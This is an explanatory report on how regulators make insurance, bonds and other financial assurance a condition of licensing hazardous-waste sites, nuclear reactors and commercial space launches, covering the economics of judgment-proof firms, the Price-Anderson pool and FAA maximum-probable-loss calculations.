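# Insurance and bonding requirements as conditions for licensing hazardous operators

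## Why a licence may depend on insurance or a bond

Financial responsibility, which many rules call financial assurance, is a legal duty to prove in advance that money will be available to pay for harm or clean-up. Governments make it a licence condition for operators whose accidents could cost more than the operators own, including reactor owners, launch companies, hauliers of dangerous goods, and operators of tankers, waste sites and mines. The operator files proof that an insurer, a bank, another guarantor or its own assets will cover a stated sum. If the proof is missing, false or out of date, the regulator can refuse or revoke the licence.

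The Four County Landfill in northern Indiana lost its authority to operate over its proof of insurance. It held "interim status", a provisional right to take hazardous waste while its application for a full permit under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) was pending. According to a Department of Justice brief in the case, Congress decided in 1984 that land disposal sites with interim status would lose it automatically on 8 November 1985 unless their operators applied for a final permit and certified that the site met the groundwater-monitoring and financial responsibility rules. The landfill's operators filed a certificate, but in *US EPA v. Environmental Waste Control, Inc* (1989) the federal court for the Northern District of Indiana held that a certificate had to be true to count, and that this one was false because the landfill's insurance fell short of the requirements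 then in force.

Requiring insurance as a licence condition gives insurers part of the licensing decision, since an operator that no insurer will accept cannot meet it. A court in South Carolina held that T & S Brass, a company with a pond of electroplating waste, had lost its interim status because it lacked the required liability policy. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1988), the court ruled that a good-faith effort to obtain insurance was no defence. In the Southern District of Ohio's *United States v. Clow Water Systems* (1988), the operator admitted that it had been unable to secure the cover at all. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded to the shortage of insurance by accepting more kinds of proof. Its *Interim Final Rule on Standards for Liability Coverage* added a corporate guarantee, and in September 1988, according to the congressional auditors at the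 GAO, the agency also began to accept letters of credit, surety bonds, trust funds and guarantees from companies other than the parent.

A requirement to carry insurance or a bond has two aims: to pay victims and to induce care. These can conflict, because a policy that pays every victim in full may leave the operator with nothing to lose. Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist of law, suspects that legislators mostly have compensation in mind. His paper *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) instead bases the case for these rules on incentives, because lawsuits are a costly way to deliver money to victims. He cites a survey in which American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out.

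### The judgment-proof problem

An operator is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account of how this reduces spending on care. If an operator spends *x* on care, an accident causing harm *h* occurs with probability *p(x)*. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. An operator with assets *y* smaller than *h* cannot pay more than *y*, so it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and the shortfall grows as its assets shrink.

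Suppose a firm with $100m in assets faces a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1bn accident, and a precaution costing $3m a year would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $10m to $5m a year, which is more than it costs. But the firm can lose only its $100m, so its own expected loss would fall only from $1m to $0.5m, and it declines the precaution. Shavell makes the general point that a negligence rule strengthens the incentive to take care because it frees a careful firm from liability. In this example, though, the rule would raise the firm's saving only to $1m, still less than the $3m cost.

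Compulsory insurance changes this calculation only if the premium falls when the firm takes the precaution. The table assumes that insurers charge the expected payout, with nothing added for costs or profit.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it (before the $3m) | Saving | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1m | $0.5m | $0.5m | No |
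| $1bn policy, premium follows care | $10m | $5m | $5m | Yes |
| $1bn policy, premium fixed | $10m | $10m | nil | No |
| $500m policy, premium follows care | $5.95m | $2.99m | $2.96m | No, narrowly |

With a fixed premium, the firm has even less reason to be careful than it had uninsured, because it no longer stands to lose its own $100m. Shavell proved in 1986 that a duty to buy full cover leads to the efficient level of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care at all if they cannot. He gave the example of an electric utility worth $200m with a compulsory $1bn policy on a nuclear plant. Because it is well insured, the utility might skip extra safety inspections or better training that its insurer would never notice. As the last row of the table shows, even a perfectly priced policy can fail if its limit is too low, since neither the insurer nor the firm pays for the $400m or so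 of harm that exceeds the policy limit and the firm's assets combined.

Compulsory cover also affects whether the firm runs the activity at all. Suppose the business earns $6m a year. Without insurance, the firm has an expected liability of only $1m, so it carries on, although the activity costs society at least $8m a year ($3m of precaution and $5m of remaining harm). If the firm must buy $1bn of cover, it pays that $8m itself, or $10m if the premium is fixed, and closes. The requirement can therefore correct this decision even if the insurer knows only the average risk and cannot see what the firm does about it.

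The economic argument for requiring insurance is that firms able to cause more harm than they could pay for will seldom buy enough cover voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims.

A regulator could instead require operators to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell compared this rule with an insurance requirement in a 2005 paper. His example assumes a 10% chance of a harm of 100, and operators who gain either 5 or 15 from the activity. Expected harm is 10, so only those who gain 15 should take part. An asset minimum of 50 keeps out those who gain 5, but it also bars every operator with assets below 50, however valuable its business. A requirement to hold 100 in cover or assets costs each operator 10 and admits anyone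 who can pay that. The best insurance requirement is therefore better than the best asset requirement where insurers can observe care.

Where insurers cannot observe care, either rule may work better, partly because paying the premium reduces the assets an operator stands to lose. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. An operator with 50 at stake takes the precaution because it reduces its expected loss by 2.50. After paying for compulsory cover, the operator has at most about 46 to lose, so the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only 2.32 and it does not take it. The figures were chosen to be close to the threshold, but the direction of the effect is general.

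Some of these results depend on the type of accident. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, modelled care that reduces the size of the harm instead of its likelihood, and found that banning judgment-proof operators completely could be the best policy. Shavell also treats care as effort, not money. If care costs money, a nearly insolvent firm pays for it partly with money its victims would otherwise have collected, so care costs the firm less. He notes that this saving is smaller when harm is less likely. For the firm above, it is about $15,000 on a $3m precaution.

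### Moral hazard and the terms of a policy

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several ways insurers limit it: leaving part of each loss with the insured, pricing each customer's risk individually, monitoring, requiring safety practices as a condition of cover, refusing to insure, and refusing to pay when the insured has broken the terms. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, holds that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates. A later section on insurers' inspections covers the empirical question of how often they do.

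A regulator who relies on an insurance contract has to consider how the terms that protect the insurer affect victims. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually with one figure per accident and another for the whole year. The federal hazardous-waste rules require a site to have cover of at least $1m per sudden accident and $2m a year, not counting legal defence costs. Otherwise, lawyers' fees could use up money meant for victims. A deductible is the first part of each loss, which the operator bears. It encourages the operator to be careful, but if the operator is insolvent, victims lose that amount unless the insurer must pay them from the first dollar and recover the deductible afterwards. An exclusion removes a whole class of events from cover, such as gradual pollution or deliberate acts, so even a policy with a high limit may not cover the accident that worried the regulator.

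The timing of cover matters as much as its amount. An occurrence policy covers events that happen during its term, whenever the victim sues. A claims-made policy covers claims that victims file during its term, usually only if the event happened after an agreed earlier date. If a tank leaks in 2026 and the neighbours discover it and sue in 2031, the operator's 2026 insurer pays under an occurrence policy. Under a claims-made policy the 2031 insurer pays, but no insurer pays if the operator has closed or stopped paying premiums by then. An extended reporting period reduces this risk by letting victims claim for some years after the policy ends. Insurers tend to prefer claims-made terms for harms that emerge slowly because they can close the accounts for each policy sooner. A regulator that accepts a claims-made policy for such a hazard needs to require either an extended reporting period or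 continued renewal after operations stop.

Regulators therefore rarely accept just any policy an operator holds. They ask for either an endorsement, which is a clause that changes the policy's terms, often in wording the regulator has fixed, or a certificate of insurance, which states that a policy of a given amount is in force. EPA accepts certificates for hazardous-waste sites and revised its wording for both documents when it introduced them. A certificate is evidence of cover, but it can be wrong, as the Four County case shows.

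### Who bears the loss under each instrument

Insurance is one of several proofs regulators accept that an operator can pay. For the cost of closing a waste site, EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) Hazardous Waste Model Permit* (2025) lists trust funds, surety bonds, letters of credit, insurance, and a corporate financial test and guarantee. Operators in other industries also use captive insurers, which are owned by the firms they insure. The instruments differ most in who ends up paying.

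| Instrument | Who pays when the money is due | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer, which spreads it over all its customers' premiums |
| Surety bond | The surety, if the operator fails to pay or perform | The operator, which must repay the surety; the surety if the operator is insolvent |
| Letter of credit | The bank, on the regulator's demand | The operator, which owes the bank; the bank if the operator is insolvent |
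| Trust fund | The trustee, from money already set aside | The operator, in advance |
| Parent guarantee | The parent company | The parent; victims or taxpayers if the whole group fails |
| Financial test (self-insurance) | The operator | The operator; victims or taxpayers if it fails |
| Captive insurer | The captive | The operator's own group, apart from any share the captive has reinsured with outsiders |

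The arrangements in the last three rows bring in little or no money from outside the corporate group. They cost the operator least, but they are weakest when an accident or a fall in prices ruins the group, as mining regulators have learned. A captive insurer deserves particular attention because its certificate looks like an ordinary insurance certificate.

Bonds suit obligations that are certain to arise and whose cost an engineer can estimate, such as closing a landfill. The model permit requires a detailed written estimate of the closure cost and financial assurance for at least that amount. A surety acts much like a lender, in that it checks whether the operator can do the work, often takes collateral, and expects to lose nothing. Insurance against an event that is certain to happen would pool little risk, so the premium would approach the cost of the work. EPA does accept insurance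 for closure, but the policy is then largely a way to fund a known cost.

Insurance suits accidents better than a bond does. Most operators will never have a serious accident, and engineers cannot predict which ones will or what it will cost. Pooling the risk is therefore worth paying for, because many operators each pay a little and the insurer bears the few large losses. A bond for the same risk would tie up each operator's credit for the full amount, and after an accident the surety would have to recover the money from a company that may already be ruined.

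### From filing to release

EPA's model permit, which is guidance for permit writers, illustrates how such a licence condition applies over time. A new site must submit proof of cover at least 60 days before it first receives hazardous waste, and the cover must be in effect before the first load arrives. The operator must then comply continuously, adjust its closure cost estimate for inflation each year, and get the regulator's approval before replacing one financial instrument with another.

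Cover can fail because of the operator or the provider. An operator that enters bankruptcy proceedings has 10 days to notify the regulator. If the bank, surety or insurer goes bankrupt or loses its authority to provide that cover, EPA treats the operator as having no cover and gives it 60 days to find a replacement. More often, an insurer wants to end its cover. It must give a cancellation notice in advance, and the notice period determines how long the operator has to find another insurer and the regulator has to act.

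If no replacement arrives, the regulator can suspend or end the right to operate, which may take only a letter. In *Vineland Chemical Co Inc v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the company certified on the deadline day that it met the groundwater and liability insurance rules but did not mention money for closure. EPA wrote to the company on 2 December 1985 that its interim status had ended on 8 November.

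Taking away the right to operate stops new waste from arriving but leaves the old waste in the ground. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1992) found that more than 800 of the country's 1,538 land disposal facilities were supposed to close in 1985 for failing the new operating requirements, which included financial responsibility. Only 257 had closed by October 1991. A regulator who waits for cover to lapse before asking who will pay may be left with a closed site and no money, so it is safer to draw on the bond or letter of credit while it is still in force.

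The operator's duty to maintain cover ends when the regulator releases it, and the timing depends on the type of harm covered. Federal rules generally let a waste site drop its accident cover once the operator and an engineer have certified final closure, but money for later monitoring and maintenance stays in place. The Florida Statutes' *Financial responsibility* (2013) required the operator to maintain its cover until the state environmental department determined that the waste was no longer dangerous and authorised cancellation. The same statute let victims sue the insurer or guarantor directly if the operator was bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts. The guarantor could use any defences the operator would have had, and owed no more than the amount it had guaranteed.

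## Nuclear reactors: proof of cover before operation, and a shared industry pool

A waste site can meet its accident insurance requirement with a policy of a few million dollars, which a single insurer can write, but a bad reactor accident could cost billions. In the 1950s, insurers had no record of past accidents to price that risk from and only a handful of reactors to spread it across.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the federal government's monopoly on nuclear material, but private companies were slow to enter because they did not know what they might owe after an accident, according to an industry submission to the Department of Energy (2021). Insurers still faced uncertainty about their own losses in 1972. *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* (McClure, 1972) describes the pools of insurers that covered damage to the plants themselves. The pools had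 earned about $47m in premiums over thirteen years and were writing policies with combined limits of $100m, so one accident could cost them more than twice what they had earned. McClure's committee of actuaries had no large nuclear losses to study, so they used their judgement and split expected losses evenly between ordinary accidents and catastrophes.

Pooling made some cover possible because each insurer took only a small share of the risk on each reactor. American insurers formed three pools in 1956. By 1959, according to *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, the largest pool covering claims by the public had 141 members. It later became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which still insures the country's power reactors. ANI says the first policies had a limit of $60m.

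Congress considered that too little to protect either the public or the companies. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, it feared that the risk of extraordinary liability would make insurance prohibitively expensive and stop nuclear power from developing. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore required operators to carry cover, promised government indemnity for claims above the insured amount, and capped total liability. The original cap was $560m, with $60m from insurance and $500m from the federal government. Congress later added a second layer of cover funded by reactor owners, and for large reactors the two private layers together came to exceed the federal commitment.

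### What an operator must file

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the Act through Part 140 of its regulations. The eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, the government's continuously updated text of the reactor rules, gave these amounts in August 2026:

| Stage or size of reactor | Cover required |
|---|---|
| Fuel on site, reactor not yet licensed to operate | $1m |
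| Up to 10 kilowatts of heat | $1m |
| 10 kilowatts to 1 megawatt of heat | $1.5m |
| 1 to 10 megawatts of heat, with some exceptions | $2.5m |
| Other reactors generating less than 100 megawatts of electricity | $4.5m to $74m, by formula |
| Power reactors generating 100 megawatts of electricity or more | $500m plus the secondary layer |

The formula multiplies $185 by the reactor's heat output in kilowatts and then by a population factor between 1 and 2. To find the factor, the operator draws a circle around the plant whose radius in miles is the square root of its heat output in megawatts. The operator then divides the population of each district in the circle by the square of the district's distance from the plant, and adds up the results. The factor is 1 if the total is 1,000 or less and 2 if it is above 9,000. For a reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat, the circle's radius would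 be about 16 miles, and the required cover would be $46.3m in a sparsely populated area. Near a city the formula would give $92.5m, but the rule caps the requirement at $74m, which was also the pool's largest policy for part of the 1960s.

For large reactors, the first $500m of cover is based on what insurers can sell, not on what an accident might cost. The Act requires the maximum available "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*. When ANI's members can offer more, ANI notifies the NRC, which raises the requirement. Since 1957, the limit has risen from $60m to $500m, more slowly than consumer prices.

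An operator must file its first proof of cover, for $1m, before the NRC will license it to store fuel at the site. ANI usually supplies a standby policy for this amount during construction, according to its engineer Seth Breitmaier on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the broker WTW. The full amount applies once the reactor is authorised to operate. The NRC reviews the proof and records its approval as a provision of the licence.

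Operators may use a private liability policy, their own resources, another form that the NRC approves, or a mixture. A company that relies on its own resources must file three years of audited accounts, and newer figures if the latest accounts are more than 90 days old. It cannot switch to another form without written approval.

An operator proves that it is insured by submitting a copy of the policy, or of its summary page, with a certificate from the insurers that the copy is true and the policy is in force. This is stronger evidence than the operator's own certificate in the Four County case, which proved false. The NRC also publishes a policy form that it will accept, and may ask insurers to show that they can meet their obligations.

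The insurers' right to cancel depends on the policy's wording. Part 140 separately requires the operator to notify the NRC of a policy's renewal, or file other proof of cover, at least 30 days before the policy ends. ANI's policies have no annual expiry date, which removes the most common cause of a lapse. They run until one side cancels and cover events as far back as their start. However, the $500m is a single limit for the lifetime of the site's policy, so each payment reduces what remains for later victims unless the insurers restore the limit.

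If a reactor's cover falls short, the NRC may suspend or revoke the licence or issue another order. The EPA had no such discretion in 1985, when waste sites lost their interim status automatically.

In March 2026 the NRC extended the insurance duty in Part 140 to reactors licensed under Part 53, its new rules for advanced designs, but left the required amounts unchanged. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the agency had finished Part 53 more than a year before the statutory deadline.

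### The secondary layer

When claims from an accident exceed the site's $500m policy, the owners of every large reactor in the scheme owe a retrospective premium, wherever the accident happened. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, of which 94 are operating and one, San Onofre 1 in California, is closed. The premium is at most $158.026m per reactor for each accident. If a court finds that claims may exceed both the site's policy and the pooled premiums, the owners can also owe a 5% surcharge.

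| Source of money for one accident | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance at the site | One policy | $0.50bn |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026m | $15.01bn |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.901m | $0.75bn |
| Total | | $16.26bn |

Owners have to pay no more than $24.714m per reactor per accident in one calendar year, so the pool can collect at most $2.35bn a year, and owners would need seven yearly instalments to pay the maximum premium. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) acknowledges that the yearly limit protects reactor owners but may delay victims' compensation.

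The size of the pool depends on how many reactors are running. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) listed 102 reactors and a yearly cap of $19.0m. The pool has since lost a net seven reactors, but inflation adjustments, which the NRC must make at least every five years, have more than made up for the loss. Each further closure would remove $158m from the pool.

Because owners have only promised to pay these premiums, the NRC checks that they can. An owner must show a guarantee of payment for each large reactor when it receives its licence and every year afterwards. It can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan facility, government securities in escrow, or certified accounts showing that it could produce the cash within three months. If an owner fails to pay, the NRC may pay on its behalf and take a lien on all its property. An owner that can afford to reimburse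 the NRC but does not do so within 120 days faces a 30-day suspension of its licence, and possibly termination.

The guarantees protect better against one owner's insolvency than against financial trouble across the industry. A severe accident might lead regulators to shut similar reactors, cutting their owners' income just as the premiums came due. A company with 20 reactors would owe up to $3.16bn before the surcharge, payable at up to $494m a year.

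The maximum premium is the same for every reactor, however safe it is. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, economists at Caltech and Stanford, criticised this in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), when the maximum was only $5m. They modelled how quickly a utility would install a new safety system that it could buy more cheaply by waiting. They assumed the system cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. With a $5m premium, the utility waited 3.81 years. Raising the premium to $65m shortened the delay only to 3.58 years, but a 30% discount for reactors with the system cut it to 1.65 years.

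The discount works because it would apply after an accident at any reactor in the country. By the paper's figures, a fleet of 100 reactors had about a 3% chance of an accident each year, so a 30% discount on a $65m premium was worth roughly $585,000 a year. These results come from a model, not observed behaviour, and the model assumes that customers never pay the premiums. Congress has since raised the maximum premium far above $65m, but it is still charged at a flat rate.

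A flat premium does give owners a reason to care about one another's safety. If a single-reactor company reduces its yearly chance of an accident that exhausts the pool by the same 0.003 percentage points, it saves about $4,700 a year in expected retrospective premiums at today's maximum, while the owners of the other 94 reactors together save about $446,000. Most of the economic benefit of inspecting a reactor therefore goes to other owners, who can secure it only by organising.

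### Liability, defences and the cap

The Act directs nearly all claims to the operator and its cover, which lawyers call channelling liability. Other property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, while ANI's site policy also protects contractors working there. A victim can therefore reach the insurance money without working out whether the valve-maker, the builder or the utility was at fault. Channelling also lets insurers commit their full capacity to one policy instead of holding some back for claims against dozens of suppliers.

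Operators must also waive most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so victims do not have to prove negligence. The NRC's test, as Dubin and Rothwell described it in 1987, required both a substantial release of radiation and serious harm outside the plant. Five deaths or hospital admissions within 30 days, or $5m of total damage, counted as serious harm. State negligence law governed smaller accidents, so the waiver did not help people injured by a minor leak.

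The operator's liability is limited to the total of the two layers of cover. Payments can exceed 15% of the fund once a court approves a plan for dividing the money. Congress has undertaken to consider further relief if the fund runs out, but the Act does not specify where that money would come from.

Reactors below 100 megawatts of electricity follow the older arrangement. They do not join the secondary layer, and the federal government covers claims above their insurance up to a limit still set at $560m. In a Congressional Research Service example, one policy of at most $74m would cover an entire proposed plant of six 77-megawatt reactors, and the government would be responsible for the next $486m. A single reactor with the same total output would need $500m of insurance and would belong to the pool. Somewhat larger modules also benefit, since six 120-megawatt reactors at one site would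 owe one retrospective premium between them instead of six.

The NRC's authority to sign indemnity agreements for new reactors lasts until 31 December 2065. Congress granted that 40-year extension in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024, rather than in the ADVANCE Act, the nuclear licensing law of the same year. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the NRC had recommended only ten years because the first advanced reactors would soon enter service. A shorter term would have made Congress revisit the small-reactor limits after seeing some of those designs operate.

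### How the insurers monitor reactors

Three private organisations inspect American reactors, and they have different stakes in what they find.

| Organisation | What it is | What it pays for | Its part in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) | A pool of commercial insurers | Claims by the public and by contractors' workers | Inspects, makes recommendations and adjusts premiums |
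| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) | A mutual insurer owned by nuclear utilities | Damage to the plant and decontamination of the site | Requires its members to join INPO |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | The industry's own inspection body | Nothing | Inspects plants and spreads good practice |

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Order Adopting Report of Examination* listed 22 member companies in 2020 and found that ANI passed 34% of its domestic liability risk to NEIL, foreign pools and other insurers. ANI employs engineers and health physicists, who specialise in radiation protection. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they visit sites, gather information for pricing, and recommend ways to make losses less likely and less severe. They also keep in touch with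 the NRC and INPO to avoid duplicating inspections.

Breitmaier said this work aims to prevent claims and to help defend against those that arise. His list of inspection subjects includes groundwater, discharges, fire protection, waste, transport, emergency response and workers' radiation doses. Good dose records can protect workers, but they also help an insurer defeat a claim. For a company new to running reactors, ANI looks first at the NRC's assessment and then at INPO's work where it is available. Using these reviews is cheaper than repeating them, but an error in either could carry over into ANI's judgement.

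ANI can refuse cover, and Breitmaier said it does not approve new policies automatically. A site in an unsuitable location may not qualify, and unresolved hazards can affect either whether a site can be insured or the "engineering rating factor" in its premium. In 1987 this factor reflected radiation exposure, regulatory performance, significant events and the integrity of the containment building. It could lower a premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%.

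The NRC puts the average premium for a single-reactor site in 2025 at about $1.1m. If the 1987 range still applied, premiums at the best and worst plants would differ by about $550,000 a year. That is more than a hundred times the $4,700 incentive from the retrospective premium in the example above, but much less than the several million dollars that utilities spent on the safety systems Dubin and Rothwell studied. ANI also places about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve and returns part of it after ten years. Since the refund depends on the whole industry's losses, a plant's own safety record only slightly affects how much it gets back.

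NEIL has more money at stake. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. The minimum is now $1.06bn per site, and NEIL is the only company that provides this cover. NEIL is a mutual owned by reactor operators, so a careless member directly costs the others money. It insures only operators that belong to INPO.

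INPO's influence comes partly from its access to a utility's directors. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), which proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, retells a case in which a utility did not act on INPO's warnings. INPO took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An insurer offering a 20% discount has no comparable power over management.

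Much of the research on whether this system makes reactors safer comes from John Gudgel. His dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), compares nuclear power with pollution and health-care cybersecurity and concludes that insurance can improve safety in firms using emerging technologies. Trout cites the dissertation for the finding that ANI shares inspection reports and recommendations with its policyholders, which it can do freely because it has no competitor to copy them. Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (2023) compares liability and property premiums with measures of reactor safety and reports a relationship between them.

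Such a relationship could arise because premiums encouraged operators to improve, or because insurers cut premiums after plants had become safer for other reasons. The NRC tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island while INPO was building up its inspections, so it is hard to separate the insurers' contribution from theirs. Gudgel makes a reasonable case that insurers are part of a system that works, but a weaker case that their premiums are the main reason it works.

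### Three Mile Island and the subsidy dispute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is the largest test of the Act so far. Insurers had $140m of cover available in the first layer. Adjusters were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuees, some of whom later returned unspent money, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The pools later settled a class action over economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003, and the NRC puts total claims and legal costs at about $71m.

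That was half the available insurance, so no other reactor owner had to contribute. No accident since has reached the secondary layer, so nobody knows how well the owners would meet a demand for billions of dollars. Three Mile Island also cost the utility far more than it cost the public. By the mid-1980s the estimated clean-up bill was $1bn, and the utility had arranged $412m of credit to replace the lost electricity. Operators therefore have a strong reason to avoid meltdowns whatever the liability rules, but these losses give them little reason to spend on measures that protect only people outside the plant.

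Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Cato Institute (2002) counted it among the implicit supports that had brought the industry tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026) argues that market conditions should determine both insurance and safety. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The service calculated a cap of $47.8bn for a similar accident at an American site, so victims would depend on Congress for the remaining $42bn or more.

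The NRC defended the Act to Congress in 2021 as a system for resolving claims promptly and fairly. Supporters add that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later, or not at all. The judgment-proof problem lends some support to this argument. Suppose a company with one reactor and $10bn in assets causes $40bn of harm. Without the Act, victims could recover at most $10bn plus any insurance the company had chosen to buy, and they would have to compete with its other creditors. Under the Act, they can expect up to $16.26bn.

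The same example supports the critics, because the company's own bill for harm to the public falls from $10bn to about $166m. Other reactor owners and ANI pay nearly all the rest up to the cap, and victims or taxpayers bear any loss above it. The Act can therefore improve compensation for victims, the main concern of its supporters, while also subsidising the operator, the main concern of its critics.

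The subsidy is harder to value, since no insurer quotes a price for the harm above the cap. Dubin and Rothwell found some evidence in ANI's premiums, which implied an accident risk at least thirty times the NRC's estimate. They suggested that either the insurance was extremely expensive to administer or insurers believed reactors were much more dangerous than the regulator did. Repealing the cap might reveal a price, as AIER hopes, but a free market would probably offer far less than $16bn of cover, leaving victims to rely on the utility's assets. Insurers have built up only $500m of capacity per site in nearly 70 years, although the law requires operators to buy all that is reasonably available.

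### Changes under way in 2026

The rules for small reactors fit new designs least well. As of March, the NRC planned to publish a final rule for microreactors and similar low-risk designs on 16 September 2026, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Under the present formula, a microreactor producing 20 megawatts of heat would need only the minimum $4.5m of cover in most places. The NRC has been studying higher amounts for reactors below 100 megawatts, but Part 140 still contained the old limits in August.

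Reactors may also face a gap in cover when they change regulators. The Department of Energy plans to authorise 11 pilot projects itself, and these will have federal indemnity rather than ANI cover. Some of their owners may later seek NRC licences to operate commercially. Breitmaier said in March that ANI was still working out whether and how it could insure these reactors. ANI's policies exclude contamination that predates them, so it will need to distinguish old radioactive material from new, which can take months on previously used sites.

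The NRC has proposed to require less financial assurance from users of radioactive materials in hospitals, laboratories and industry. Licensees that hold more than a threshold quantity of material must set money aside for decommissioning, the clean-up when they stop work. Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026) describes a proposed rule of 18 May that would generally raise those thresholds and disregard materials with half-lives of 120 days or less. The NRC considers the present thresholds out of proportion to the risk. Comments closed on 2 July. If the rule takes effect, more licensees could operate without first proving that they can pay for their clean-up.

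## Space launches: cover set by a calculated maximum loss

A rocket operator must buy an amount of cover calculated for each launch, whereas every large American reactor carries the same $500m policy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, bases the required launch cover on the vehicle, its route, and the people and property below.

Federal law (51 U.S.C. 50914, official govinfo text) requires a company with a launch or reentry licence to buy insurance, or show that it can pay in another way, for the "maximum probable loss" from claims by third parties and the federal government. Third parties, who have no part in the launch, may claim for death, injury or property damage, and the government may claim for damage to its own property. Under the FAA's detailed rules (14 CFR Part 440, eCFR version of August 2026), a company may not begin a launch until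 it has shown that it complies, and the FAA can suspend or revoke its licence if it fails to comply.

### How the FAA calculates the amount

The maximum probable loss is the largest loss that the FAA reasonably expects from a launch. Under Part 440, losses to third parties count as reasonably expected if they have at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. Losses to government property and personnel count only if the chance is at least 1 in 100,000, partly because government staff at a launch accept more risk than the public does. Rarer accidents can cost more than the required cover, according to the FAA's guidance on financial responsibility.

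An applicant first describes the mission to the FAA, including the trajectory, flight sequence and staging, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Renews Financial Checks for Licensed Space Launch Companies* (2025). The FAA then models how the vehicle could fail, how likely each failure is, and where the debris would fall. Its software simulates a wide range of accidents and estimates the casualties (deaths and serious injuries) in each. The FAA counts $3m for each casualty and adds an amount for property damage based on the number of casualties. This produces a range of possible losses with a probability for each, and the FAA uses the loss at the threshold as the maximum. It calculates separate amounts for the period before launch and for the flight.

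The table shows the last step for third-party losses. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out property damage.

| Casualties | Chance of at least this many | Loss at $3m each | Loss at $5m each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 | $3m | $5m |
| 4 | 1 in 1 million | $12m | $20m |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90m | $150m |
| 200 | 1 in 100 million | $600m | $1bn |

At the present threshold and $3m per casualty, the operator would need $90m of cover. The accident with 200 casualties would not affect the amount, because its probability is below the threshold. If the FAA used a threshold of 1 in 1 million instead, the requirement would fall to $12m.

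The statute also caps the required cover at $500m for third-party claims and $100m for government property, or less if the world insurance market cannot supply those amounts at reasonable cost. The Secretary of Transportation must review the caps every year and propose changes to Congress.

Recent accidents show how much the calculated maximum loss depends on the estimated probabilities. ProPublica's *We're too close to the debris* (2026) reported that three of the five test flights of SpaceX's Starship in 2025 ended in unexpected explosions, two of which dropped burning debris over busy air routes. One aircraft with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel and crossed a debris zone to reach an airport. At $3m per death, claims for everyone aboard would have totalled $849m, far above the ceiling. The FAA did not suspend the licence after the explosions. It told ProPublica that it limits the number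 of aircraft exposed, which makes a catastrophe "extremely improbable". If the FAA puts the chance of such a collision below 1 in 10 million, the collision adds nothing to the cover SpaceX must buy.

According to Zafar's *SpaceX Starship Launch Insurance Requirement Jumps To $198 Million*, the FAA's May 2020 licence for short test flights of a Starship prototype in Texas required $198m of cover for claims arising from flight, up from $100m for earlier tests. At $3m per casualty, $198m corresponds to at most 66 casualties. Zafar also reports a requirement of $300m for work before launch, but this figure is doubtful because it would mean the FAA expected the prototype to cause more damage on the ground than in the air.

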